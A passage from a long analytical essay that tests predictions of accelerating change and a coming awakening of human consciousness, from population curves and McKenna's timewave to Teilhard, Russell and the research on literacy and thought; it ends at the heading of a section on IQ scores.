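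Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that population growth would stop if the birth rate fell by about half, to slightly more than two children per family, but they thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up a control mechanism to achieve this. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Some governments, notably those of China and India, used coercion, but Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without it. The United Nations projects that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

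This is strong evidence against extending a curve just because it has fitted well for a long time. Two thousand years of data contained no sign that families would shrink, because for most of that time the conditions for it did not exist. The curve described a process in which better living conditions led to population growth, and it stopped fitting once better conditions led people to choose smaller families.

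The slowdown in population growth is much weaker evidence against acceleration in general, because technology could go on accelerating without population growth. Sandberg reports that the cybernetician Heylighen compares the change to a shift in biology from having many offspring quickly to having few and investing more in each. Better-educated people may invent more, so the technological half of Korotayev's model could keep growing while the population half slows. This is possible, but a claim about how inventive people are is far harder to test than one about population, which anyone can check against a census.

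The move to smaller families changed behaviour and, to some degree, values, and someone might argue that it was itself a change in human consciousness. But it happened gradually, over decades, and it slowed the acceleration that was supposed to cause such a change.

### The timewave

Terence McKenna, an American writer on psychedelic drugs, derived a curve he called the "timewave" from the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination. The book has 64 hexagrams, each a stack of six broken or unbroken lines. In *Derivation of the Timewave from the King Wen Sequence of Hexagrams*, McKenna interpreted them as 64 irreducible elements that make up time, much as chemical elements make up matter. According to Scientific American's *Was Psychedelic Guru Terence McKenna Goofing About 2012 Prophecy?*, the timewave was supposed to chart the rise and fall of creative or "novel" events throughout history,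 including wars, plagues and scientific advances.

*The Four Number Sets* describes the construction in two steps. The first turns the traditional order of the hexagrams, the King Wen sequence, into 384 numbers, which is also the total number of lines in the hexagrams. The second applies a "fractal transform" that repeats the pattern at different scales to make a continuous wave. There are four competing versions of the 384 numbers, and one dispute is over whether to include an operation called the half-twist.

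To place the wave in history, its user has to pick a "zero point". *The Mathematical Definition of the Timewave* gives the original one as 6 a.m. Colombian time on 21 December 2012. So the forecast date was an input to the formula, and any other date would have produced an equally good wave.

In *Autopsy for a Mathematical Hallucination?*, the mathematician Matthew Watkins (1996) condensed the first step into a single formula and concluded that there was no rational basis for thinking the result measured anything that could be called novelty. McKenna introduced the article and called it the strongest critique so far. In *Watkins Answered by Terence McKenna*, he restates the problem as whether his way of turning the hexagrams into numbers preserves the qualities it was meant to measure, then tries to assign the numbers again more carefully.

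Peter Meyer, who made the fractal step rigorous, offers a different defence in *The Watkins Objection is Not Fatal*. He separates the wave as a mathematical object from McKenna's use of it. But he concedes that the 384 numbers have no meaning in themselves, so even a sound theorem about the fractal gives no reason to expect anything to happen on a particular Friday in December. When the day passed uneventfully, it counted against McKenna's interpretation, but it wasn't evidence about acceleration, because the timewave had never measured acceleration.

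### Lists of milestones

Other forecasters count turning points in evolution and history, such as the first cells, language, printing and the computer. If each gap between turning points is a fixed fraction of the gap before, the gaps add up to a finite total and the series runs into a limit date. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins put this into a formula for "mindsteps", fundamental changes in how people see the world, which Sandberg reproduces:

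Mₙ = −30,629 + 98,048 × (1/4 + 1/4² + … + 1/4ⁿ)

Mₙ is the year of the nth mindstep. Each gap between mindsteps is a quarter of the one before, so the sum in brackets approaches one third and the dates converge on 2053. The formula gives mindsteps in 1543, when Copernicus published his sun-centred astronomy, and in 1926. It has three adjustable numbers and is fitted to five data points, a count that Sandberg marks with an exclamation mark.

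According to the same formula, a mindstep took place in 2021 and another is due in 2045. The formula doesn't include a description of a mindstep, so one person could say the 2021 mindstep was the pandemic, another could allow a slightly later date and choose chatbots, and a third could say that nothing happened. Whoever compiled a list of past turning points had the same freedom, and could have left out an event that didn't fit the spacing without realizing it.

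A second problem is that even an honest compiler knows more about recent times, and recent events seem more dramatic. Suppose someone with no theory lists ten events from the past hundred years, ten from the nine hundred years before that, and ten from the nine thousand before that. The average gap between events falls from 900 years to 90 and then to 10, so change appears to accelerate towards a climax in the compiler's own lifetime. A scholar with the same habits in 1500 would have found the climax around 1500.

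Theodore Modis, a physicist, tried to reduce the problem by gathering turning points from many different sources. He estimated how much each had added to the world's complexity, assuming that a turning point added more the sooner the next one followed. An S-shaped curve fit best, with the present about halfway along it, which implied that change would soon start to slow. Kurzweil plotted the same points and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. Modis then attacked Kurzweil's method and questioned whether the data were independent, which matters because several lists that repeat the same textbook history amount to only one source.

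Fixing a physical measure in advance would leave less room for choice about which events to count. The anthropologist Robert Aunger restricted his list to new ways of controlling flows of energy. Sandberg reports that the gaps between these transitions shrank over the long run, which suggests that the acceleration is not just an effect of how we remember the past. But the gaps had stopped shrinking over the last century, and Aunger took this to rule out a technological singularity.

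### Curves that flatten

Growth in any one field usually flattens. The standard equation for this is X′ = r(K − X)X, where r is a constant and K is a ceiling. Growth is almost exponential while X is small and slows to zero as X approaches K. David LePoire found that the fraction of results completed in each subfield of physics roughly followed this pattern, and that physics as a whole passed its midpoint around 1925.

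Believers in acceleration can reasonably reply that when one technology nears its limit, another takes over, and that a series of S-shaped curves can rise faster than any one of them. Kurzweil made these handovers part of his theory. Meyer and Vallée, in work that Sandberg cites, had argued in 1975 that growth in fields as different as power, speed and typesetting was made up of smaller S-curves, but they expected the overall acceleration to end in either some soft form of regulation or a catastrophe.

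The history of the world economy partly supports the reply. The economist Robin Hanson found that estimates of world output over two million years fitted three successive modes of exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Each time, a new source of growth replaced the old one. But the growth rate within each mode was roughly constant, and a smooth curve rising towards infinity fitted the figures less well. If Hanson is right, history has already had at least two breaking points, and they came from particular innovations, such as agriculture, that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating earlier output.

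It is also unclear how long the handovers can continue. The physicist Geoffrey West and colleagues modelled cities in which doubling the size more than doubles the output. With unlimited resources, such a city would grow to infinity in finite time. Because resources are limited, it faces collapse unless an innovation lifts the limit and starts a new cycle. The larger the city is when a cycle starts, the sooner it needs the next innovation, so innovations must come faster and faster. People need time to invent, build and learn to use things, so at some point they will be too slow unless machines do the inventing, as in growth models of AI research.

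Even then, more activity may not mean more important change. Sandberg attributes to Rescher a rule that the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of total investment. If so, exponentially growing budgets would produce great discoveries at a steady rate, along with many lesser ones. The numbers of papers, patents and machines could all accelerate while the discoveries most likely to change how people think kept arriving at the same pace.

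### What an infinite value means

Johansen and Sornette took up von Foerster's problem four decades later and added figures for world output and stock markets. They tried several versions of the growth curve, one of which, fitted to population alone, put the singularity in 2078. After allowing for oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, they settled on 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and the economy. Forty more years of data had therefore made the predicted date about twenty-five years later. They warn that many different curves fit such data almost equally well, and *End of the world in 2026?* likewise finds that the population figures are compatible with an end date around 2100.

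They treat a singularity in a formula as an idealisation that marks the approach of an abrupt change of regime, similar to a phase transition in physics, and do not expect an infinite population in 2052. Newton's law of gravitation gives an infinite force between two points at zero distance, and physicists conclude that the law no longer applies there. By the same reasoning, population growth must leave its old path before the critical date. They interpret the 1970 peak in the growth rate as a sign that the change has already begun. Growth would then depart from the formula about eighty years before the singular date, which is only about 4% of the two thousand years they studied.

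This reading fits the mathematics, but it also makes the forecast harder to disprove. A slowdown eighty years early could equally mean that the formula was wrong. "Abrupt" here means abrupt on a chart covering two thousand years. A change that took several generations would look sudden on that chart, but it could happen without anyone noticing a break in their own life.

Above all, the formula does not show what the new regime will be. Someone in 1960 who accepted this reading would have known that the pattern of population growth had to change before 2026, but could have expected famine, war, emigration into space, a spiritual awakening or smaller families, all of which fit the equation equally well.

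## The argument that humanity is about to awaken

Predicting an awakening in particular requires an argument about minds as well as a curve of accelerating change. The most ambitious such argument comes from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955). Peter Russell later adopted much of it and shortened the timetable from thousands of years to a lifetime or less.

### From matter to the noosphere

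Teilhard wrote his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, between 1938 and 1940. He assumed that everything has an outside, which physicists study, and an inside, which is some degree of mind, though far too faint to notice in a molecule. EBSCO's *The Phenomenon of Man by Pierre Teilhard de Chardin* summarises the law he built on this: the more complex and organised a structure is, the more developed its consciousness.

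Teilhard added to this law the idea that evolution passes through critical points, where a gradual rise in complexity suddenly produces a new state. Life began at one such point, he thought, and reflective thought at another. He compared the beginning of thought to boiling. Water at boiling point gets no hotter when heated further, but its molecules break loose as vapour. In his account, nervous systems had been growing more complex for over 500 million years when the "psychical temperature" of our ape-like ancestors reached boiling point. A tiny further change then made consciousness aware of itself, so that humans not only know things, as animals do, but also know that they know. This was how he explained why humans differ so little from apes in anatomy but so much in how they live.

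In his 1947 essay *The Formation of the Noosphere*, Teilhard de Chardin argued that reflection also changed the direction of evolution. Earlier forms of life had kept branching and moving apart, but human groups drew together as they spread over the globe, because thinking beings can communicate. They formed what he called the noosphere, a layer of thought around the Earth. Its inheritance passes through schools, libraries and laws as well as genes.

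In Teilhard's view, machines free people from drudgery and also help to create a collective consciousness. He observed that a new tool soon belongs to everyone, that each machine increasingly depends on all the others, and that together machines tend to form one network around the Earth. He compared humanity to a "Brain of brains", though he acknowledged as a major difference that nerve cells don't think. Techgnosis' *Mind and Philosophy* adds that in the early 1950s he stressed the global reach of radio, cinema and television, and drew attention to "the insidious growth of those astounding electronic computers".

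Teilhard expected another critical point. In *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, he described mankind becoming as coherent as it can, technically and intellectually, and then entering a state of instability and metamorphosis. The process ends at the Omega Point, a centre in which all personal consciousnesses unite while each remains itself. *The Cosmo-Mystic* explains that Teilhard identified this point with Christ.

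### Medawar's criticism and the defence

The biologist Peter Medawar, in *The Phenomenon of Man*, a 1961 review with the same title as the book, called the greater part of it nonsense. Much of the review is about Teilhard's style, but it also contains four objections to the argument:

- Teilhard presented the book as a scientific treatise, yet used words such as "energy" and "force" as metaphors while relying on their scientific authority. Consciousness is sometimes an energy, sometimes a dimension and sometimes a kind of particle.
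- He claimed that complexity grows in geometrical progression, but nobody can measure complexity on a single scale of that sort.
- Evolution has no main track leading to bigger brains. To find one, Teilhard had to set aside the plants and pass awkwardly over the insects.
- He confused information with consciousness. A fertilised human egg contains richer genetic instructions than a bacterium, but that doesn't make it more conscious.

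The last objection is the most serious because the forecast depends on the disputed link between organisation and consciousness. If evolution had only produced more organisation, extending the trend would give a more organised humanity but not a more conscious one.

A further problem with the boiling comparison is that Teilhard could measure neither the control parameter, "psychical temperature", nor the order parameter, consciousness. He also believed that nobody could be halfway across the threshold, so thought must have appeared between two individuals, presumably a parent who lacked it and a child who had it. Yet he conceded that the difference might have been as invisible as intelligence is in a newborn baby, and that scientists could say nothing about the crossing itself. He therefore had no observation that would distinguish his main example of a phase change in consciousness from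 a gradual change. A diagram in *The Phyletic Structure of the Human Group* labels the future phase change, the critical point of collective reflection, "conjectural".

Medawar's review deeply offended the theologian C. E. Raven, who wrote a book in Teilhard's defence. *Teilhard de Chardin Scientist and Seer*, a review of Raven's book, suggests he was probably offended because Medawar had refused to take Teilhard's intellectual standing seriously. Julian Huxley, the biologist who introduced Teilhard's book to English readers, had praised its speculation as disciplined by logic. Raven's and Huxley's respect for Teilhard does not answer the objections.

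A better defence is to treat the parts of the theory separately. Medawar himself accepted that evolution often brings greater order. People do inherit knowledge through teaching, and their machines do depend on one another, whether or not molecules have an inner life. Vidal (2021) takes a similar approach in *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*, which goes through the whole 1947 essay and updates it with current science. This approach can save much of what Teilhard wrote about society, but not the Omega Point, which depends on the rule that consciousness rises with complexity.

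The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made a milder criticism in 1960, which Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023) reprints. He admired some passages but found the text so ambiguous that people with opposite views could read it with equal enthusiasm. That ambiguity may also help explain how Teilhard acquired such different heirs.

### Russell's case for a Wisdom Age

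Russell, in *A Singularity in Time*, says that Teilhard placed the Omega Point thousands of years away, though he thought radio, television and the first computers were bringing it closer. Russell believes that if Teilhard had seen the internet, he would probably have realised that it could come very soon. His own argument runs as follows:

1. Evolution speeds up because each stage builds on the ones before. Computer makers, for example, did not have to reinvent factories or global distribution.
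2. Particular trends flatten, but what is really evolving is intelligence, by which he means the organisation and use of information. He sees no limit to how fast it can evolve.
3. Human knowledge will soon be instantly available to everyone, and its growth will then level off.
4. The next stage is wisdom, which determines how people use what they know.
5. Awakening to wisdom is often sudden, and teachers can spread it through the internet.
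6. Since each stage takes a fraction of the time of the previous one, a "Wisdom Age" could dawn in years rather than decades.

The claim about building on earlier stages is plausible for technology, though Russell's biological example is less convincing. He writes that cells produced exact clones of themselves until sexual reproduction began, after which evolution went a thousand times faster. But Medawar, correcting a similar remark by Teilhard, pointed out that even the simplest living things exchange genes. More generally, building on earlier work makes the next step easier only if that step is no harder than the last.

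Russell's definition of intelligence is broad enough to cover DNA, eyes, printing and the internet. Something that fits it will nearly always be growing, so the claim that intelligence keeps growing is safe but uninformative. The claim also gives no reason to expect human wisdom next. Machines that organise and use information better than people would also continue the trend, and Russell accepts that they might arrive. He denies only that this would be a singularity in the mathematical sense, because change would keep getting faster afterwards.

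He confuses access to knowledge with discovery when he argues that knowledge will level off. He compares it to high-speed internet connections in the United States, where growth slowed once most homes had one. A household that has a connection doesn't need another. But if everyone could read every existing book tomorrow, researchers could still make discoveries, probably faster.

The claim that humanity will move from knowledge to wisdom relies on a hierarchy of data, information, knowledge and wisdom. The hierarchy classifies what people know, but that doesn't mean societies go through its levels in order. Russell's own examples of wisdom are mystics and saints, most of whom lived long before search engines. If they could become wise without plentiful knowledge, it is unclear why plentiful knowledge should produce wisdom now.

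Russell also uses "wisdom" to mean both good judgement about whether a decision will help or harm and the discovery, which he attributes to the mystics, that there is no separate self behind our experiences. A person may have either without the other, as when a mystic gives all his money to a swindler. Humanity would need good judgement to avoid catastrophe, but the sudden awakenings Russell describes are changes in the sense of self. He needs evidence that such changes reliably lead to good judgement.

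### From faster communication to deeper insight

Russell is right that people can now find spiritual teachings that a century ago were available only in certain places. But they still have to follow those teachings. A video of a piano lesson can reach a million people in a day without reducing the hours each of them has to practise. Russell allows for this when he says that awakening comes suddenly once the necessary groundwork is done. If the groundwork takes ten years, finding the teachings sooner shortens the process very little.

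The same network also competes for the attention that practice requires. Russell himself later complained that social media and constant upgrades were leaving people less time for themselves, their families and their friends. He assumes that the internet helps contemplation overall, but its effect would need to be measured. He even suggests, without giving evidence, that it might transmit *darshan*, an Indian term he uses for the direct transfer of higher consciousness from one person to another.

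The inference from individuals to a population is just as doubtful. Even if each awakening takes a second, the population changes suddenly only if awakenings cause further awakenings.

Arithmetic shows how strong this effect would have to be. If 10,000 people are awake today, and each of them awakens one other person every five years, the number doubles every five years. Reaching eight billion takes almost twenty doublings, or about a century. Starting with a million people would only shorten this to 65 years. To get from 10,000 to everyone in ten years, each awakened person, including those who awoke recently, would have to awaken someone new about every six months. This assumes that nobody relapses, dies or is uninterested.

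The laboratory groups that switched from one name to another did so much faster, but their members could change names in a single round and earned money for matching their partners. People can pick up the language of awakening in a similar way, so a survey might find a sudden increase in people who say the self is an illusion, though few of them had experienced anything unusual.

Russell's best answer is his suggestion that brain research might lead to a direct method of awakening people. A safe, cheap procedure could remove the need for years of preparation and then spread like any other treatment, which would make a rapid change easier to imagine. But nobody has discovered such a method, and we can't infer from acceleration in general whether one is possible.

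### What contemplative practice has changed

There is evidence that some people change a great deal. Lifeboat Foundation's *Contrasting Human Futures* (2017), an article by the futures writer Gidley, cites Michael Murphy's archive of 10,000 studies of unusual human abilities, collected over forty years. Murphy's subjects include Catholic mystics, Sufis, martial artists and elite athletes, and he regards their abilities as the developing organs of a future human nature. The archive can show what is possible for a few people, but it can't show how common the abilities are or whether they are spreading, because Murphy selected his cases for being exceptional.

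Trials with ordinary participants have found much smaller effects. *Meditation Programs for Psychological Stress and Well-being* (Goyal et al., 2014) combined 47 trials with 3,515 participants. After eight weeks, mindfulness programmes had reduced anxiety by 0.38 standard deviations and depression by 0.30. A reduction of 0.38 would make the average meditator less anxious than about 65% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if meditation had no effect. Three to six months after the start, the effect on anxiety had fallen to 0.22. Goyal and colleagues found no evidence that meditation worked better than active treatments such as exercise or medication. These benefits are worthwhile for an anxious person, but they are much smaller than a change in human consciousness.

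The effects may be smaller still when an institution tries to reach everyone. The MYRIAD trial (Kuyken et al., 2022), which included more than 8,000 pupils in 84 UK schools, tested mindfulness lessons taught to whole classes of pupils aged 11 to 13. After a year, pupils who had taken the course were doing no better in risk of depression, behaviour or well-being than those who had received their school's usual social and emotional teaching.

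Neither result disproves sudden awakening, because short courses are very different from decades in a monastery and the researchers measured mental health, not enlightenment. But short courses are the easiest training to deliver to large numbers of people over a network. If they produce modest changes and deep changes require long practice, the training that spreads most easily will have the weaker effect.

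For changes in whole populations, Gidley relies on Duane Elgin and Coleen LeDrew, who drew on values surveys from 43 nations and concluded in 1997 that "a new global culture and consciousness have taken root", marked by ecological concern and an ability to reflect on oneself. The surveys are at least the right kind of data, since they cover people who never volunteered for a meditation course. But a gradual shift in survey answers would not be a phase change, and it might have little to do with contemplation. Rising incomes or more schooling could also make people more concerned about the environment and more used to talking about themselves.

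### Russell's later turn

Russell no longer expects most people to awaken in time. In *Blind Spot*, an essay he wrote shortly after the 2016 US election, he argues that humanity may be gone in a century or so. He thinks people who picture human life hundreds of years from now silently assume that change will have slowed down, which he considers impossible because every innovation makes further innovations easier.

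As change gets faster, he argues, people, economies and ecosystems have less time to adapt, and eventually they break, like a wheel spun too fast. Even if change stopped accelerating, it would continue at top speed. He suggests that technological civilisations on other planets might all be short-lived too, which would explain why we have not heard from any.

In this essay he calls it "most unlikely" that more than a select few will ever enjoy a shift in consciousness. He also argues that it wouldn't help much if everyone did. Wiser people would put their inventiveness to better use, but they would keep inventing, so the acceleration would continue.

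Russell is gentler in tone in *The Evolutionary Explosion*, also titled *Forgiving Humanity*. He says nobody is to blame, because any intelligent species with hands and speech would have ended up in the same position. His earlier essay asked whether humanity was heading for breakdown or breakthrough, and he now expects both together. He thinks the last generations might still come to understand the universe and their own awareness, and he wonders whether the next phase of the explosion could be one of consciousness.

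So Russell has drawn almost opposite conclusions about most people's future from the same premise of unstoppable acceleration. This supports the suspicion that the premise never favoured an awakening over other outcomes. The premise doesn't make the new forecast right either. If stress breaks the systems people need to invent things, invention slows down. Such a breakdown could be terrible, but it would also limit acceleration, which he says nothing else can do, and it could take effect well before the species died out. Russell replies that any survivors would start innovating again and return to the same point. That is possible, but humanity would then have a long-term future, with interruptions.

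*The Evolutionary Explosion* reports that apes, dolphins and elephants recognise themselves in mirrors, and that many human abilities exist in simpler forms in other animals. This counts against Teilhard's sharp threshold between animals that know and people who know that they know. The mirror evidence for continuity is doubtful, because recognising a reflection isn't the same as reflecting on one's thoughts, but it does suggest that self-awareness comes in degrees. If the first great awakening was gradual, it gives little support to predictions that another will be sudden.

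### Two images of the future

In *Changing Images of Man* (1982), Oliver Markley and Willis Harman contrasted two images of the future. Human beings themselves develop in the "evolutionary transformational" image, while existing technical trends continue in the "technological extrapolationist" one. Gidley turns this into a choice between "human-centred" and "technotopian" futures. A human-centred future requires education, greater equality and deliberate psychological and spiritual development. A technotopian future relies on machines, drugs and genetic changes to improve people, which she considers dehumanising.

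Gidley acknowledges that she is oversimplifying, and the people in this debate do not fit neatly into two camps. Teilhard wanted humanity's spiritual fulfilment but thought machines were helping to build the collective mind. He also influenced Huxley, who in 1957 used the word "transhumanism" for humanity's power to transcend itself while remaining human. Technologists later adopted the word to mean enhancement by machines. Russell wanted people to find inner peace and expected the internet to help.

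The two sides of the inward view also disagree about how the change would happen. Gidley argues that people have to choose it and work at it, and she criticises the technotopians for believing that technology determines a society's values. Russell thought evolution was carrying humanity towards wisdom at increasing speed. If Gidley is right, nobody can forecast a date, because the outcome depends on what people do. Her confidence that machines would stay limited now looks misplaced. She called machine superintelligence a science-fiction concept and suggested that a fifth "AI winter", a period of disappointment and reduced interest, might be about to begin, which did not happen.

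*The Consciousness Explosion* (2024), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with Gabriel Axel Montes, combines the two images. Its subtitle describes it as a guide to a "technological and experiential singularity", which makes self-improving machines and transformed human experience parts of one expected event. The book therefore doesn't have to choose between inner development and AI, and it replaces the hope that the internet will make people wiser with a potentially more powerful cause. But giving both changes one name doesn't show that the first would cause the second. A machine clever enough to help people transform their minds could also distract or manipulate them, and it might advance quickly while they changed slowly or not at all.

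## Whether earlier technologies changed how people think

Writing has the longest record of any information technology whose effects on the mind can be studied, and scholars have claimed larger effects for it than for most other inventions. Walter Ong, a historian of rhetoric and, like Teilhard, a Jesuit, called technologies "interior transformations of consciousness" and thought this was most true of those that affect words. If he was right, a change of the kind Teilhard and Russell predicted has already happened at least once, and it should have left evidence.

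### Havelock, McLuhan and Ong

The classicist Eric Havelock argued in *Preface to Plato* (1963) that Plato banned poets from his ideal state because they stood for an older way of thinking. Before writing, the Greeks kept what they knew in memorised verse, mostly about people's actions. Havelock thought the Greek alphabet, the first with a full set of vowels, made a more detached kind of thought possible. In later work he traced how early philosophers coined abstract nouns for matter, space and motion, and wrote "is" where Homer had used verbs of action. Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian scholar of literature and media, made a similar claim about print in *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962). He thought that reading lines of identical type had trained Europeans to think visually, in sequence and alone.

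Ong (1986), in *Writing Is a Technology that Restructures Thought*, explains how this could work. A spoken word is gone as soon as someone has said it, so people without writing have to keep their knowledge in forms that stick in the memory, such as proverbs, rhythms, stock phrases and stories. They must also keep repeating it, which leaves little energy for exploring new ideas. A text does the remembering for them and stays still while they go back over it and take it apart. Ong thought that this made a series of mental operations possible, or at least far easier:

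- treating knowledge as an object, separate from the person who knows it;
- telling what somebody said apart from an interpretation of it;
- defining words by means of other words;
- studying the logic of an argument apart from its power to persuade;
- following the long, exact chains of cause and effect that philosophy and science need;
- asking what it is to exist, as distinct from what happens.

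He says that literate people who try to think of the word "nevertheless" for two minutes without picturing any letters will fail, while someone from a wholly oral culture would have no such trouble. This is a good example of a technology changing how people imagine words, but the items on the list concern how people reason.

Ong thought the change was gradual. He wrote that writing grew out of speech by stages, that it had social causes itself, and that an oral culture may take many hundreds of years to die out. He also warned against treating writing as the cause of every later change. A cruder idea, often attributed to the anthropologist Jack Goody, is that literacy by itself drives a society from tradition to rationality. The psychologists Cole and Cole call this the "Goody myth".

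Much of the evidence for the strong thesis comes from old texts, which is a problem because an illiterate Greek who reasoned closely would have left no record of it. Some of Ong's confidence in the alphabet was also misplaced. He was certain that China would adopt one once everyone could speak Mandarin, but most people in China now speak it and schools there still teach characters.

Perell's *Orality and Literacy Book Review* quotes Ong's list of things that an oral culture "simply does not deal in", including geometrical figures, abstract categories, formal logic, definitions and self-analysis. The list closely matches the tasks that a Soviet psychologist, whom Ong cites, had used in Central Asia fifty years earlier to test whether people without writing think differently.

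### Luria in Uzbekistan

Alexander Luria led expeditions to villages and mountain pastures in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in 1931 and 1932. He had planned them with his colleague Lev Vygotsky, who was too ill to travel. Soviet officials were collectivising the farms and opening schools, so people who had until recently lived in much the same way now lived very differently from one another. According to a note in *Science*, quoted in *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes*, Luria wanted to record the changes that follow "higher and more complex forms of economic life" and a rising cultural level.

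In *The Making of Mind*, Luria describes five groups. Two were illiterate people in remote villages: women who took no part in modern social life, and peasants who still farmed for themselves. The others were women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, collective farm activists (many barely literate), and women at a teachers' school. His team talked with them in tea houses and around campfires, usually several people at a time, and introduced the tasks as if they were riddles.

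Village women named drawn shapes after objects such as a plate, a tent or a bracelet, while the trainee teachers used only geometrical names. In the sorting task, Luria's team showed an illiterate peasant called Rakmat a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet, and asked which ones belonged together. He kept all four, reasoning that tools are no use without wood. When the team suggested that a child did not belong with three adults, he replied that the boy could run and fetch things for them. People with only a year or two of schooling put the tools, or the animals, in one category and left out the odd item.

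The best-known task used syllogisms, in which two statements imply a third. Luria's team told people that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. They then asked what colour the bears there are. Many illiterate villagers refused to answer because they had never been there. People with some schooling gave the expected answer at once. Luria concluded that formal schooling and new kinds of work had changed how people thought, and that this could happen relatively quickly. He used a phrase with Marxist origins to describe the shift, calling it one from "sensory to rational consciousness".

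His own transcripts suggest something less drastic. A 37-year-old villager was told that cotton grows only where it is hot and dry, and that England is cold and damp. He said that cotton wouldn't grow there if it was cold, but that people like him had never been anywhere and didn't know whether it was. His logic was sound, but he wouldn't take a stranger's word about England. Asked about the bears, he said he would believe an old man who had seen a white one. Other villagers, when pressed to go only by the words, reluctantly drew the right conclusion. The groups differed at least partly in their willingness to treat an unverified statement as true for the sake of argument. This difference in reasoning habits is important for science, but it doesn't mean the villagers were unable to reason.

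Luria's account also omits how many people gave each answer. He compared different people rather than following the same ones through school, so those who joined the courses may already have thought differently. The trained groups had gained some literacy, some schooling, planning meetings and new responsibilities all at once, and his comparison cannot separate their effects.

A small modern repetition supports the idea that work matters too. Glozman (2018), in *A reproduction of Luria's expedition to central Asia*, gave similar tasks to ten nomadic herders and twenty villagers in northern Kamchatka, all with primary education. A quarter of the herders and none of the villagers grouped pictures by situation instead of category. A quarter of ten isn't a whole number, so either some herders skipped the task or the figure is wrong. In either case, the result depends on two or three people.

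### A script that people learn without school

The best test of literacy's effects separately from schooling comes from the Vai of north-western Liberia, who invented their own syllabic script in the nineteenth century. A friend or relative usually teaches it in two weeks to two months, without a classroom, so researchers could look for the effects of reading in people who had never had a Western education. *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history by the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition, reports that about 20% of the people surveyed could read Vai, 16% knew some Arabic, which they learned mainly to recite the Qur'an, and 6% had learned English at government or mission schools.

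Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole did this in fieldwork between 1973 and 1978. *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (Spinuzzi, 2018), a review of their 1981 book, says they had Luria's expedition in mind. In *Literacy without Schooling* (1978), they report giving questionnaires and tests to more than 700 Vai adults. The tests included sorting and reasoning tasks on which other psychologists had based claims about literacy. People with more years of formal schooling did better. People who could read only the Vai script did not do significantly better than those who could not read at all.

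They next tried tasks about language, such as defining words, distinguishing an object from its name and explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. Vai readers had a small advantage on some of these, most consistently on the grammar task. LCHC's explanation is that people who write letters often argue over whether a phrase is proper Vai. Scores on the different tasks hardly correlated, so there was no sign that reading had produced a general awareness of language.

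Scribner and Cole then reversed their approach, observing how people used the script and designing tasks that needed the same skills. In one task, people learned a simple board game and explained it to someone who had never seen it, first face to face and then in a dictated letter. Vai readers gave far more of the necessary information both times. They usually began by saying what kind of thing they were about to describe, as Vai letter-writers do. In another task, people listened to recorded sentences in which the speaker paused between syllables. Experienced Vai readers understood these better than anyone else, presumably because the script has no spaces between words and its readers are used to piecing syllables together. They had no advantage when the speaker paused between whole words instead.

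Reading and writing changed people, but in ways closely tied to what they read and wrote. On every task, some people who could not read scored highly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that literacy turns one kind of mind into another.

Even the effect of schooling may be narrower than it looks. LCHC compares the usual tests to judging carpenters by how well they saw, which could show that carpentry improves sawing but not that it makes people better ballet dancers. In Yucatán, Cole and others could compare people of the same age who had different amounts of schooling. Schooled and unschooled people did equally well on problems that depended on how everyday things work together. The schooled did better when a problem required sorting things into classes, unless the experimenters made the classes obvious. Unschooled people were more likely to treat hypothetical questions as questions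 of fact, as Luria's villager had done.

Ong's defenders can reasonably reply that the Vai used their script mainly for letters, lists and accounts, not for publishing philosophy, and that those who could not read it still lived among people who could. Scribner and Cole themselves warned that it is "a big jump" from the history of a culture to the development of one person. They expected that where people use writing for many different purposes, the separate skills would add up to something more general. But this version of the thesis attributes the change in thinking to a whole society of books, schools and offices, and building such a society takes far longer than learning a script.

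### The reading brain

Learning to read does have visible effects in the brain, and they appear quickly. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) points out that literacy became widespread too recently for brain circuits to have evolved for it. Readers have to retrain circuits that already did something else. In skilled readers, a patch on the underside of the brain's left half, called the visual word form area, responds strongly to written words.

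Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues published the main comparison of readers and illiterate people in 2010. They scanned the brains of 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil, of whom 10 were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults and 31 had learned as children. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* summarises the results. In readers, the brain's word area responded to script, early visual responses were stronger, and written sentences could activate the whole left-hemisphere language network. A region that processes speech sounds also responded more strongly in readers. The word area responded less to faces in readers than in illiterate people, and Dehaene's team wondered whether reading might slightly impair face perception.

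Comparing readers with non-readers at one time raises the same doubt as Luria's study, since the two groups differ in wealth and much else. Following the same people as they learn to read removes most of that doubt. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times, before and during their first year at school. The children's knowledge of letters and their reading speed rose sharply, and a patch of cortex that responded specifically to words appeared within months. Responses to faces and other things stayed largely stable, so the children did not obviously lose anything by learning to read.

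Adults can change in this way too. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, found that about six months of reading lessons altered the links between the visual cortex and deeper parts of the brain in illiterate adults in India. However, *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* reports that men with at least eight years of schooling had no more neurons in part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, than men with four years or fewer.

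Learning to read is the clearest case of a technology changing minds suddenly, since a child goes from seeing shapes to seeing words within a year. But the brain circuits that change mostly process writing and speech. Musicians and taxi drivers also have measurably unusual brains, and evidence of learning on a brain scan isn't evidence that someone's values or sense of self have changed.

### A century of IQ scores

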